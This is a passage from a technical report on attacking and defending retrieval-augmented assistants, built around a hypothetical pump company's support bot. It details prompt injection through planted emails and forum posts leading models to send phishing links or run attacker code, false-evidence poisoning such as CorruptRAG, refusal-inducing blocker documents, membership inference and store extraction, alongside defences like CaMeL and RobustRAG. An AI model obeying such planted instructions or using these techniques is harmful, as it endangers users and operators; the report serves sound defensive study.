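| About 15 chosen tokens | Typically over 80%, on the two hard collections MS MARCO and ArguAna |

The attack's success depended on the score of the fifth-best genuine document, which is the threshold s_k(q) that any planted chunk has to beat. On MS MARCO, this score was as high as 0.82 when the attack failed, compared with an average of 0.75 when it succeeded. The size of the collection made no visible difference.

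Newer and larger embedding models gave no protection. On a collection of financial questions, the planted text reached the top five results for 90 to 100% of questions with each of the eight models tested. The attack is less effective when the attacker doesn't know which model the target uses. Tokens chosen with another model worked against OpenAI's at most 30% of the time.

The "never" in the table applies to an instruction that has nothing to do with the question. A forum post that gives real advice about the P40 and adds one sentence for the assistant doesn't need special tokens to be retrieved, because the advice is relevant. In Chang and colleagues' later tests on email, repeating the user's question was enough to reach the top five results every time in four of five tasks.

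### What happened after retrieval

Chang and colleagues then tested whether language models followed the hidden instructions. In a plain RAG system, the attack caused a dozen open models to answer "Yes" to between 10 and 100% of questions, with an average of about 65%. The versions of Llama 3 with extra training to follow instructions obeyed more often than those without it.

They also built an email assistant that could search a mailbox, send messages, list contacts and run code. It worked on real emails from Enron and answered ten common questions, each with one hostile email planted in the mailbox. With the version of the attack that combined chosen tokens and the user's question, retrieval succeeded at least 98% of the time. The rest depended on the model and on what the email told it to do:

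| Attacker's goal | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Give a fixed answer | 16% | 4% |
| Send an email with a phishing link | 84% | 74% |
| Send a phishing link to every contact | 98% | 84% |
| Run the attacker's code, single agent | 2% | 22% |
| Run the attacker's code, team of agents | 80% | 36% |

Each figure comes from only 50 runs, and both models are obsolete, so these rates are a poor basis for predicting what a current model would do. Chang and colleagues suggest that the rate jumped from 2% to 80% in the team because the agent that ran the code received it from a trusted teammate and never saw the email it came from. This problem may also affect models newer than GPT-4o.

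Paraphrasing the question before searching lowered retrieval by less than ten percentage points on most collections, and the loss disappeared when the attacker prepared for several wordings. Chang and colleagues did not test keyword search or rerankers. Yang and colleagues trained a reranker that stopped almost all planted instructions, so Wexcombe's system might do better than the email assistant did, although those instructions weren't written to get past a reranker.

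### The case that models are "inherently confusable"

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published David C's argument that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. The argument starts from SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a form field and the website passes the command to its database. Programmers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data separately, so the database engine can't interpret the data as a command.

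A language model has no separate channel for data. In David C's words, "there is only ever 'next token'". Marking, training and detection are all attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't have one. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers should assume that an attacker can sometimes misuse any tool the model can call, and limit the damage this could do. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, a language model may be the wrong component for the system.

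OpenAI also conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

Defenders who train models to separate instructions from data, or who mark the boundary between them, can reply that models can learn the distinction even when both arrive in a single stream of text. People read orders quoted in a newspaper without obeying them, and a model could learn to do the same. On some tests, injections already succeed much less often than they did. Ye and colleagues agree that a model that correctly identified the source of text could resist even new attacks, but they think current models mostly recognise attacks that resemble those in training, so each new kind needs a new patch.

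David C's argument shows that nothing in the design guarantees the separation, but it takes experiments to find out how often a well-trained model will fail. An operator needs to know both. A rate of one failure in a thousand may be fine for an assistant that recommends pump parts but unacceptable for one that can email personnel files.

### Marking, training and detection

Marking retrieved text is the easiest defence, and an application can add it without the model supplier's help. The code puts the text between tags or changes its appearance, and the company instructs the model to treat marked text as data. David C notes that Microsoft found marking makes injection harder. But weak models remain vulnerable, and about a quarter of the hidden instructions in Guo and Wei's test worked despite a warning in the prompt.

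Suppliers can also train a model to rank instructions, so that the company's outrank the user's and text from tools has no authority. This is difficult for a support assistant because technical documents consist largely of instructions. The model has to pass on "close the inlet valve" to the support agent and ignore "open a ticket for a free pump", although both are commands in retrieved text. Sometimes the support agent wants the assistant to follow a document, for example to fill in a ticket according to the steps on a wiki page.

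Another drawback, as Ye and colleagues point out, is that a model that resists attacks by treating anything similar as suspicious will treat some of its real user's requests the same way. A model that refuses every upload to block attacks, for example, can't help an employee who needs to upload a file.

A detector is a separate program that looks for injections before the model acts. Simple lists of forbidden phrases are nearly useless, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Better detectors are themselves trained models. Anthropic uses detectors it calls probes to inspect the results of tools, and its September 2026 system card, a report on safety tests, gives attack success rates with and without them. The figures below are for Claude Fable 5.1:

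| Test | Without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier automated attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browsing, attacks prepared on an older model | 2.64% | 0% |

In the browsing test, the last column also includes a classifier that checks each action. None of the tests covers question answering over documents, so Wexcombe can use them to compare defences but not to estimate its own risk.

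Against the stronger attacker, the probes stopped more than three quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. But they barely reduced the number of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once. Given 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, it succeeded in 38 without probes and in 36 with them. Anthropic says this attacker had an unrealistic advantage because it trained on the scenarios it was tested on.

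The 56.87% also combines results from two models, Fable 5.1 and the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic passes a request to Opus 4.8 when a safety classifier suspects that it involves hacking, and every successful attack in that test came from a request that Opus 4.8 answered. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and none of those attacks succeeded, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.1%. That is a very good result, although the classifier had already removed the requests it considered most suspicious. A company that rents a model should ask whether another model will answer some of its requests.

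### Fixed tests and persistent attackers

Attack success rates are much lower on a fixed set of attacks. Gray Swan, a security company, keeps a benchmark of attacks that worked on several models in its public competitions. In Anthropic's report, 0.1% of these attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 on a single attempt, and 1.0% succeeded within 15 attempts. The rate within 15 attempts was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others.

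Scores like these go out of date. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5 when the model came out. Anthropic's September report gives 4.8% for the same model on an updated set with 670 additional attacks. Other changes to the test may explain part of the increase.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) shows that attackers who adapt to a defence can get past many defences that looked strong on fixed tests.

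The number of attempts matters too. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

$$P_k=1-(1-p)^k$$

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates of 4.7% for one strong attack, 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred, on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured rates are lower, presumably because some targets resist however often the attacker tries, but they are still far above the rate for a single attempt.

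A poisoned forum post stays in the index and, without any work by the customer, has another chance to succeed whenever somebody asks a question that retrieves it. These chances aren't independent, because the text is always the same, but the questions and the other chunks around it change.

Newer models aren't always more resistant to injected instructions. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 describes similar setbacks. Wexcombe should repeat its injection tests whenever its supplier changes the model.

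### Giving the model no more rights than the author

All the defences so far try to keep the model from obeying hostile text. David C recommends concentrating on safeguards outside the model, which limit what happens if it does obey. One simple rule came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. For a question from user u with retrieved chunks D_q, this gives

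$$\mathrm{rights}(\text{model})=\mathrm{rights}(u)\;\cap\bigcap_{c\in D_q}\mathrm{rights}(\mathrm{author}(c))$$

If the support agent's question retrieves only wiki pages, the assistant may open a ticket, because employees wrote all the retrieved text. If it retrieves even one forum post, the assistant loses that permission, because the customer who wrote the post doesn't have it. Code outside the model then blocks any request to open a ticket, regardless of the post's wording. This protection depends on metadata that correctly identify each author.

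The rule should cover reading as well as acting. Customers aren't allowed to read personnel files, so the assistant shouldn't put a customer's forum post and a personnel note in the same context. Otherwise, an instruction in the post could get the model to include the note in its output, possibly in a link that sends it outside the company.

The drawback is that the assistant becomes less useful just when it has found outside information. A support agent who reads about a new fault on the forum may well want to open a ticket about it. A customer could even disable the ticket function for questions about every common fault by posting text about each one. Wexcombe can avoid most of this by letting the assistant draft tickets, as long as the agent reads each one before submitting it.

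### Planning before reading

An assistant can also decide what to do before it reads anything untrusted. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes several designs that work this way.

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model receives only the user's request and lists the tools it will use. Code then refuses any action that isn't on the list. When the support agent asks how to clear a pressure alarm, the plan is to search and then answer. The forum post may contain an instruction to open a ticket, but the plan doesn't include one, so the code refuses the call. Wexcombe should log the refusal, since it may help locate the post. David C also advises watching for failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several tries to get an attack right.

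If the agent asks the assistant to find the procedure and open a ticket containing it, the plan includes opening a ticket. A fixed plan protects the choice of actions but not everything in them, so the post still can't add another action, though it can influence what the ticket says.

An assistant with a fixed plan also can't adjust its actions to what it finds. If a wiki page says that P40 pumps with a certain serial number need an urgent recall ticket, the assistant can report this, but it can't open the ticket unless the user's request already allowed for it.

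Another pattern processes every document in a separate call to the model and accepts only a narrow result, such as "yes" or "no". To count how many forum posts mention a flooded sensor, Wexcombe could run one call per post and have ordinary code add up the answers. A hostile post could then falsify its own answer but couldn't affect the others. This works well for counting and sorting but badly for questions that require comparing documents, which is often the reason for using RAG.

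### Tracking data outside the model

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, a system from Google and ETH Zurich that tracks each piece of data through the whole task. CaMeL divides the work between two models and a program that runs outside both.

Suppose Wexcombe's assistant could send email, and the support agent asks it to send the technician on duty a summary of the latest advice on P40 alarms. The first model receives only this request. It writes a short program that looks up the technician's address in the staff directory, searches for the advice, has it summarised and sends the result. The second model reads the retrieved text and writes the summary, but it can't use any tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program step by step. It records where each value came from and who may read it.

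Before the email goes out, the interpreter checks these records against the company's rules. The summary comes partly from a forum post, but the address comes from the staff directory, so the message passes a rule that only the directory may supply recipients. If the post contains an instruction for the second model to send the summary to a different address, the instruction has no effect, because that model can't send email and the program doesn't take an address from its output.

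In a different task, the agent might ask the assistant to reply to whatever address a customer gave in a post. The address would carry the label "forum", and the interpreter could block the message or ask the agent to confirm it. This is close to Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, since the right to use a value is attached to the value.

CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that handle untrusted data, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. Someone also has to write the rules for every tool. If the rules are too strict, employees will get so many confirmation requests that they stop reading them.

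The guarantee covers actions and data movement, not the quality of the summary. A hostile instruction in the forum post can still make the second model leave out the warning about the inlet valve, and the interpreter will deliver the incomplete summary to the right technician. For an assistant that answers questions and has no other tools, tracking the data would be a lot of work for little extra protection. Wexcombe's ticket function needs much less than CaMeL, because a fixed plan and a button for the agent to press would remove most of the risk.

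## False and disruptive evidence

A language model can ignore every hidden command in a forum post and still give a wrong answer, because it is supposed to answer from the passages it receives and prefer them to what it learned in training. If Wexcombe changes the P40's reset procedure, for example, the assistant should follow the new wiki page. The same behaviour can lead it to repeat a false procedure from a forum post, even if nothing in the post looks like an instruction to a machine.

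Suppose the wiki has the correct advice to close the inlet valve before resetting a P40. A hostile post could work against that advice in three ways:

| Method | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Make a false claim | "You can reset a P40 with the inlet valve open." | The assistant repeats the claim or reports both versions |
| Discredit the true answer | "Older guides say to close the valve. That no longer applies." | The assistant dismisses the wiki page |
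| Provoke a refusal | Text that makes the question look unanswerable or dangerous | The assistant gives no procedure |

### Calling the true answer outdated

A bare false claim has to compete with the correct passages retrieved beside it, unless the attacker fills the top k as PoisonedRAG did. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents CorruptRAG, an attack that plants only one text per question. The attacker repeats the question so that the retriever finds the text, describes the correct answer as outdated, and claims that the latest data confirm the false answer. The attacker must know the question and its correct answer but needs no access to the retriever, the model or the other documents.

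Zhang and colleagues tested 100 questions from each of three collections, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, with k = 5. CorruptRAG succeeded 84 to 98% of the time on four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o. The black-box version of PoisonedRAG, also limited to one text, succeeded 52 to 83% of the time.

Adding more correct passages to the context works well against plain false claims but did much less against CorruptRAG. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini, it cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG's only from 97% to about 80%. CorruptRAG's texts don't need to outnumber the correct ones because they give the model a reason to disregard them. Zhang and colleagues also tested a language model as a detector. It caught 95% of texts with explicit commands but only 10% of CorruptRAG's, and it wrongly flagged 20% of clean texts.

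### Naming the right answer and rejecting it

*DenialRAG*, from August 2026, tests a single planted passage of at most 100 words that names the correct answer and explains why it is supposedly wrong. In one example, the question is how many episodes season 4 of the television series *Chicago Fire* has, and the correct answer is 23. The planted passage gives 24, claims that old summaries listed 23 because they counted a two-part finale as one episode, and appeals to updated network records.

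The study used the same three collections and k = 5, with 100 questions per collection that the system answered correctly before the attack. DenialRAG succeeded 31 to 94% of the time across eight models. The table gives the range over the three collections for five of them, with one planted text per question:

| Model | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | DenialRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 61–73% | 70–85% | 86–94% |
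| GPT-4o | 25–44% | 36–57% | 41–61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 35–49% | 46–60% | 48–60% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40–66% | 80–91% | 62–77% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30–46% | 69–91% | 31–44% |

GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-4o against all three attacks. On GPT-5.5, calling the answer outdated worked about twice as well as denying it. The paper's explanation is that a strong model may know from training that the season had 23 episodes, but can't tell from training whether that has changed since. OpenAI has released better models than GPT-5.5, but the explanation should hold for any model whose training stops at some date.

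Removing the denial lowered DenialRAG's average success rate on four models by 17 percentage points. Extra passages again gave little protection. With up to 20 passages in the context, the attack still succeeded at least 83% of the time on two small models.

These rates may be somewhat too high. The study counted an attack as successful if the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the reply, so "some sources give 24, but the correct number is 23" would be scored as a success. Models that discuss conflicting sources would look more vulnerable than they are.

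### A falsehood spread over five documents

A reviewer who reads each document separately might catch a passage that argues strongly for one answer. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and Praça, September 2026) describes an attack that spreads the argument across five planted documents per question. Each is a neutral paragraph of about 120 words, of which only 19 to 29 favour the false answer. For example, one document presents selected details that make the false answer plausible, and another mentions it as established background. None of the documents mentions the correct answer.

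The tests covered 108 configurations, using 100 matched pairs of questions from HotpotQA and MS MARCO, and two models, Llama 4 Scout and gpt-oss-120b. A regression estimated how much each choice changed the attack success rate on average:

| Change in the system | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The attacker poisons two databases instead of one | +11.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b replaces Llama 4 Scout | +8.8 |
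| k rises from 2 to 5 | +7.6 |
| Graph-based search replaces keyword search | −6.4 |
| The operator adds a second database | −8.4 |

Raising k helped this attacker because the mild passages work best when the model reads several together. Adding a second database, a copy of the first, gave genuine passages another chance to appear. If the attacker poisons both copies, the two effects nearly cancel (11.0 − 8.4 = +2.6), so Wexcombe would gain nothing from a second store that ingests the same forum.

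Pereira and colleagues conclude that the attack can succeed about as often as direct poisoning while being harder to detect. Their evidence on detection is weaker. They scored visibility with their own system, which gives the most points to sentences containing the false answer, and they wrote the documents to contain few such sentences. The test doesn't show whether a human reviewer would miss the documents.

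Wexcombe's limit of one forum post per answer would stop a customer from getting all five documents into one context, but it wouldn't stop an employee from doing so with five small edits to the wiki.

### Blocker documents

An attacker may only want to stop the assistant from answering. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) describes "blocker" documents, each of which makes a system refuse one particular question. The system may say that the context lacks information, that an answer could encourage harm, or that an answer would be misleading. A restaurant owner could use a blocker to keep bad reviews out of an AI-written summary. Unlike a false answer, a refusal gives users no claim to check, and it looks like ordinary caution.

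A blocker is a document that makes the system refuse to answer a particular question. It consists of the question itself, which gets it retrieved, and 50 tokens that cause the refusal. To find those tokens, a program starts with 50 exclamation marks and replaces one token at a time. It tries each variant on the target system and keeps the one that produces the answer closest in meaning to a refusal. The finished blocker contains no hidden command, but in many settings it worked better than a document that did. When the retriever returned five passages per question, they included the blocker more than 97% of the time for its own question and never for unrelated questions. Genuine passages still made up most of the context.

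Models with higher safety scores tended to be more vulnerable, presumably because safety training makes them quicker to refuse. An operator who picks the model with the best safety score could therefore make this attack easier.

The search for the right tokens takes up to 1,000 rounds of 32 variants each. If Wexcombe's index updates once a night, a customer who tests one variant per update by editing a single forum post could need about 88 years. They would more likely practise on a similar system or use one of the simpler methods that Shafran and colleagues also tested, such as asking a language model to write the blocker. Wexcombe should log each refusal with the passages retrieved for it, and investigate when the assistant stops answering a question it used to handle.

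### Answering from each passage separately

All of these attacks exploit the fact that the model reads the planted text together with the genuine passages. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, prevent this with a defence called RobustRAG:

1. The retriever returns k passages as usual.
2. The model answers the question k times, each time from one passage, and replies "I don't know" if that passage is irrelevant.
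3. Code combines the answers. For a multiple-choice question, it picks the one with the most votes.

A passage that discredits the others now affects only its own vote, and a blocker produces one refusal out of ten.

Open questions are harder because two correct answers can use different words. One version of RobustRAG counts how many of the separate answers contain each keyword, drops the rare keywords, and has the model write a final answer from the rest without the passages. With ten usable answers, the default setting for short answers keeps any keyword that appears in at least two, so an attacker needs two planted passages to introduce a new word. Another version adds up each possible next token's probabilities across the separate runs and builds the answer from the totals.

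For some questions, Xiang and colleagues can prove that no planted text would change the result, as long as the attacker controls at most b of the k passages. In a multiple-choice vote, b planted passages push out the b lowest-ranked genuine ones, and each can add one vote to the runner-up. If v₁ and v₂ are the winner's and runner-up's votes from the remaining genuine passages, the winner is safe when

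$$v_1-v_2>b$$

Suppose an agent asks whether the inlet valve should be open or closed during a reset. The ten best genuine passages, taken alone and in order of rank, give these answers: closed, closed, closed, open, closed, closed, don't know, closed, open, closed. The two that give "open" are about another pump. The attacker wants "open" to win:

| Planted passages (b) | Genuine votes, closed–open | Lead | Worst final vote, closed–open | Certified? |
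|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–2 | 4 | 6–3 | Yes |
| 2 | 6–1 | 5 | 6–3 | Yes |
| 3 | 5–1 | 4 | 5–4 | Yes |
| 4 | 5–1 | 4 | 5–5 | No |
| 5 | 4–1 | 3 | 4–6 | No |
| 10 | 0–0 | 0 | 0–10 | No |

In the last row, the planted passages fill the top k, and every vote goes to the wrong answer. The main PoisonedRAG test came close to this. RobustRAG cannot recover genuine passages that the retriever left out, so its guarantee depends on something else keeping b small, such as the limit on forum posts.

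The certificate applies to test questions for which researchers know the genuine passages and the correct answer, but Wexcombe would see only the final vote. Replacing one planted passage with a genuine one can narrow the lead by at most two votes. If b passages are planted, a final lead of more than 2b therefore means the same answer would have won without the attack, though Wexcombe would have to assume a value for b.

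### What RobustRAG certified in 2024

Xiang and colleagues ran the certification on Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B with ten passages from Google Search, one of them under the attacker's control. Certified accuracy is the share of questions for which the answer is correct whatever that passage contains:

| Questions | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 78–81% | 69–71% |
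| RealtimeQA, open | 61–71% | 31–38% |
| Natural Questions, open | 53–62% | 26–36% |

The certified figures are lower bounds. On open RealtimeQA questions, the keyword version with Mistral 7B had a certified accuracy of 38% but answered 72% correctly under the attacks in the study. Certified accuracy fell to zero when the attacker controlled five of the ten passages.

RobustRAG also worked fairly well against an attack its designers hadn't seen. In the *DenialRAG* tests on Natural Questions, it cut that attack's success rate from 60–89% to 8–18%, depending on the model. On HotpotQA, up to 42% of attacks still succeeded. The scoring could account for part of that, because HotpotQA includes yes-or-no questions and "I don't know" contains the letters "no".

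The voting defense took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG. It also works badly when an answer needs two passages. If one wiki page gives the valve position and another the time to hold the button, neither gives the whole procedure. Putting passages into small groups helps, but it leaves fewer votes, and one planted passage can corrupt its whole group's vote.

### Keeping the passages that agree

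*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also starts by answering from each passage separately. A second model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and code finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it picks the one with higher-ranked passages. The language model receives the full text of the chosen passages, so it can write a longer and more detailed answer than it could from keywords.

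The table compares the defences on GPT-4o-mini with ten passages. The attacker controlled either the first or the last passage and put a hidden command in it. The biography scores, out of 100, come from a language model acting as judge:

| Defence | News questions (RealtimeQA), no attack | First / last passage attacked | Biographies, no attack | First / last passage attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
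| None | 77% | 49% / 64% | 81 | 66 / 10 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 71% | 68% / 70% | 61 | 60 / 61 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% / 76% | 80 | 78 / 79 |

Most of the improvement is in long answers. The guarantee is weaker than RobustRAG's because it depends on the error rate of another model, the contradiction checker. It assumes that the attacker controls at most a fifth of the passages, and that the checker mistakes two genuine answers for a contradiction less than 1/(2m) of the time, where m is the number of genuine passages. That limit is about 6% with eight genuine passages and about 3% with 16. The checker was right 91% of the time on an ordinary benchmark and 70% on an adversarial one. Those scores don't measure exactly this kind of error, but they give little reason to treat the theorem as a guarantee for a real system.

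*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the repeated calls to the language model by comparing embeddings. It forms many small combinations of passages, looks for the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the combinations, and uses the one at its centre. With 20% of the retrieved texts poisoned on MS MARCO, attacks succeeded 1% of the time and accuracy was 71%. The method has a proven limit on how far an attack can shift the combined embedding, provided that more than half the combinations are free of planted text. With ten passages taken in pairs, 28 of the 45 pairs are clean if two passages are planted, but only 21, fewer than half, if three are. Even when the limit holds, it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *RAGSentinel* (2026) is another recent defence based on geometric consensus.

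### Giving some sources more weight

A second version of ReliabilityRAG, designed for larger sets of passages, gives more weight to higher-ranked ones. The system draws 20 random samples of two passages each from the top 50, and each passage is 10% less likely to be drawn than the one ranked just above it. The first passage appears in about four of the 20 samples, and the fiftieth usually appears in none. With Mistral 7B on RealtimeQA, accuracy was 72% when the attacker controlled the last-ranked passage but 54% when they controlled the first.

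Researchers disagree about whether rank deserves this trust. Shen and colleagues have web search in mind, where companies have spent more than two decades fighting manipulation of their rankings. Xiang and colleagues refuse to rely on rankings or dates because attackers can manipulate both. Their caution seems right for a company's own vector database, where a customer can get a forum post ranked first by copying the question into it.

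Wexcombe should base the weights on each passage's recorded source instead. Suppose a wiki page counts 1 and a forum post 0.2. Six planted posts would add up to 1.2 and outweigh a single wiki page. If code also caps the forum's total at 0.5, no number of posts can outweigh one page. This cap, like the limit on forum posts, depends on correct source labels, which signed provenance helps to protect. But the weights reflect a judgement about who writes in each source, and that judgement will sometimes be wrong. Under this rule, an outdated wiki page would outweigh ten customers who had correctly reported a new fault.

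### Comparing passages with the model's own knowledge

A defence called AstuteRAG has the model check the retrieved passages against what it learned in training. In the DenialRAG tests, this cut the attack's success rate on GPT-5.2 from 62–77% to 8%. On GPT-5-mini the attack still succeeded 60–68% of the time, and on DeepSeek-V4 the defence made almost no difference.

All of those questions were about public facts. On the news questions in Shen and colleagues' tests, AstuteRAG lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 77% to 60% even without an attack, possibly because the model relied on old knowledge instead of the new passages. Tan and colleagues also find that checks against the model's own knowledge are limited when the model lacks the knowledge to recognise a false passage. TrustRAG's knowledge check has the same problem with questions about the P40. It would be safer for the assistant to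 show the agent a conflict between its sources than to resolve it from memory.

### Citations

A citation shows where a claim came from, not whether it is true. If the assistant advises leaving the valve open and cites forum post 8812, the citation can be accurate, because the post does contain that advice. Software that checks whether a cited passage supports the answer catches claims the model made up, but it will pass this one because the attacker planted the passage to support it.

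Citations are still useful if people read them. A support agent who sees that the only source for a safety procedure is one forum post can look for a better source. Several citations may look like independent confirmation even when one person wrote all the documents, as in the attack by Pereira and colleagues. The assistant could show the author and date beside each link, along with any retrieved passages that contradict the answer. A refusal usually has no citations, so when a blocker document causes one, only the log shows which passages the model received.

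### Tracing a bad answer to its passage

When someone reports a wrong answer, Wexcombe can look for the passage that caused it if it logged the exact chunks, their versions and their order. An engineer reruns the question, leaving out a different passage each time. If the answer becomes correct only when forum post 8812 is missing, that post is the likely cause. The engineer should repeat each run, because a model can give different answers to the same input.

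Removing one passage at a time fails when several planted passages support the same falsehood, because the others remain. Asking the model to answer from each passage alone will find those that state the falsehood outright, but it may miss weaker ones that mislead the model only in combination. An engineer can test every combination of five passages in 31 runs. Ten passages would take 1,023 runs, which is still practical for a serious incident.

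Researchers have also automated the search. Tan and colleagues describe RAGForensics, which repeatedly retrieves candidate texts and has a language model judge them. A well-written false passage may also fool a language model used as the judge. Yang and colleagues also cite *Who Taught the Lie?*, a 2026 paper on assigning responsibility for poisoned knowledge.

Once Wexcombe has found the passage, it can put it on the withdrawal list, check the author's other documents, and use its logs to find everyone who received an answer based on it. The search may also lead to a page that was written in good faith but is out of date. Tracing identifies the text that changed the answer, but an engineer still has to find out whether the text is false and why somebody wrote it.

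## What answers, links and actions can reveal

An assistant can breach confidentiality even when every answer it gives is true. Suppose Wexcombe opens its assistant to customers on its website and adds its engineers' service reports to the index. The assistant may use the reports to advise customers, but customers may not read them, because each report names another customer and describes that customer's site. Xu and colleagues call such material protected knowledge, which may support an answer but which the system must not reveal beyond what a stated policy permits.

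The reports can leak in three ways. An answer can repeat a passage that names another customer. A competitor can ask thousands of ordinary questions and rebuild the collection from the answers, even if each answer is acceptable by itself. Or planted text can make the model send part of a report to an outsider who never used the assistant.

### Answers that repeat protected text

In the crudest attack, the attacker asks a question so that the retriever fetches relevant chunks, and adds an order to print everything in the context. *Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested three attacks that rely on such orders or on jailbreaks. Without defences, one of them produced answers that overlapped almost completely with the stored text. Combining intent detection, keyword filtering and a warning in the prompt blocked all three attacks on all five collections. *SNAPRAG* (2026) generates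 the queries with an algorithm instead of a language model, which makes the attack cheaper, but it still uses overt commands.

These filters make leaks less likely but can't guarantee to prevent them. The permission filter in the search protects personnel files more reliably, but it can't protect the service reports from customers, because the assistant has to read those reports to answer customers' questions.

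### Guessing whether a document is in the store

Sometimes the mere presence of a document is sensitive. Suppose a competitor has obtained a draft report about a flooded pump at a hospital and wants to know whether Wexcombe filed it. Finding out from the assistant's answers is called membership inference. Arzanipour and colleagues define it as a game:

1. A referee flips a fair coin b. If b = 1, the referee picks a document d* from the store. If b = 0, the referee picks one that isn't in it.
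2. The attacker sees d*, sends a query and receives the answer.
3. The attacker guesses the coin's value. Call the guess b̂.

Guessing at random wins half the time, so the attacker's advantage is

$$\mathrm{Adv}=\left|\Pr[\hat b=b]-\tfrac12\right|$$

An advantage of 0 means the answers reveal nothing about membership, and 1/2 means the attacker can always tell.

An early attack, in *Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?* (2024), pasted the document into the query and asked whether it appeared in the context. Detectors easily recognise that question. Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, replaced it with 30 ordinary-looking ones. A language model reads the target document and writes a short description of its subject, followed by yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer without it. Another model supplies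 the correct answers. The attacker then scores the assistant's replies:

$$S=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\mathbb 1[r_i=g_i]-\lambda\,\mathbb 1[r_i=\text{don't know}]\big)$$

Here n is the number of questions, r_i the assistant's reply and g_i the correct answer. Each bracket counts 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the penalty for "I don't know". With λ = 0.5, an assistant that gets 24 of 30 questions right and answers "I don't know" to two scores 0.77, while one that gets nine right and answers "I don't know" to 15 scores 0.05. The attacker sets the threshold score using similar documents known to be outside the store.

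Naseh and colleagues tested an attack that guesses whether a document is in the store. They used four language models and three scientific and medical collections, testing 1,000 documents inside the store and 1,000 outside it for each collection. The attack guessed correctly 84 to 96% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. With the threshold set so that it misclassified only 1% of absent documents as present, it found 26 to 91% of those present. Two detectors flagged 1.2% and 5% of its questions. Each document cost less than two cents to test.

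Testing with even odds that a document is in the store makes the attacker's job look easier than it often is. If only one in a hundred candidate documents is in the store, a positive result at that threshold of 1% false positives is right between 21% and 48% of the time. The attack also needs the document's text, and works badly on short or generic documents. Similar documents in the store can produce false positives because they answer the same questions. But a competitor who has a copy of one distinctive report would probably get a reliable answer about whether it is in the store.

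### Copying the store with ordinary questions

An attacker can also extract documents they have never seen. Wang and colleagues' attack, IKEA, starts from the assistant's general topic, which is usually public. It lists related concepts and writes a natural question about each one. When the assistant can't answer, IKEA avoids similar concepts. After a useful answer, it moves to a concept related to that answer but as far as possible from the previous question.

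Wang and colleagues state that IKEA extracts over 91% of text chunks with 256 questions. That number matches their efficiency score, which divides the number of distinct chunks retrieved by the number of places available:

$$\mathrm{EE}=\frac{\text{distinct chunks retrieved}}{k\times\text{number of questions}}$$

Efficiency is therefore a share of the most chunks the questions could retrieve, not of the whole knowledge base. With four chunks per answer, the setting in one test, 256 questions can retrieve at most 1,024 chunks. An efficiency of 91% would then be about 930 chunks, less than 1% of the 112,000 entries in the health collection. The Pokémon collection has only 1,270 entries, so the 61% efficiency there would cover about half of them.

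Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, measured the share of the store directly. Their attack, RAGCRAWLER, collects the facts from each answer in a knowledge graph and looks for gaps. If it has learned the repair for two faults but not for a third, it asks about the third. The attacker sees only the answers. The tests used samples of 1,000 documents, with ten retrieved for each question:

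| Collection | Share retrieved within 1,000 questions, four language models | Questions needed for 70%, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID | 47–54% | 4,040 |
| SciDocs | 52–72% | 1,163 |
| NFCorpus | 63–84% | 595 |
| Healthcare | 65–81% | 568 |

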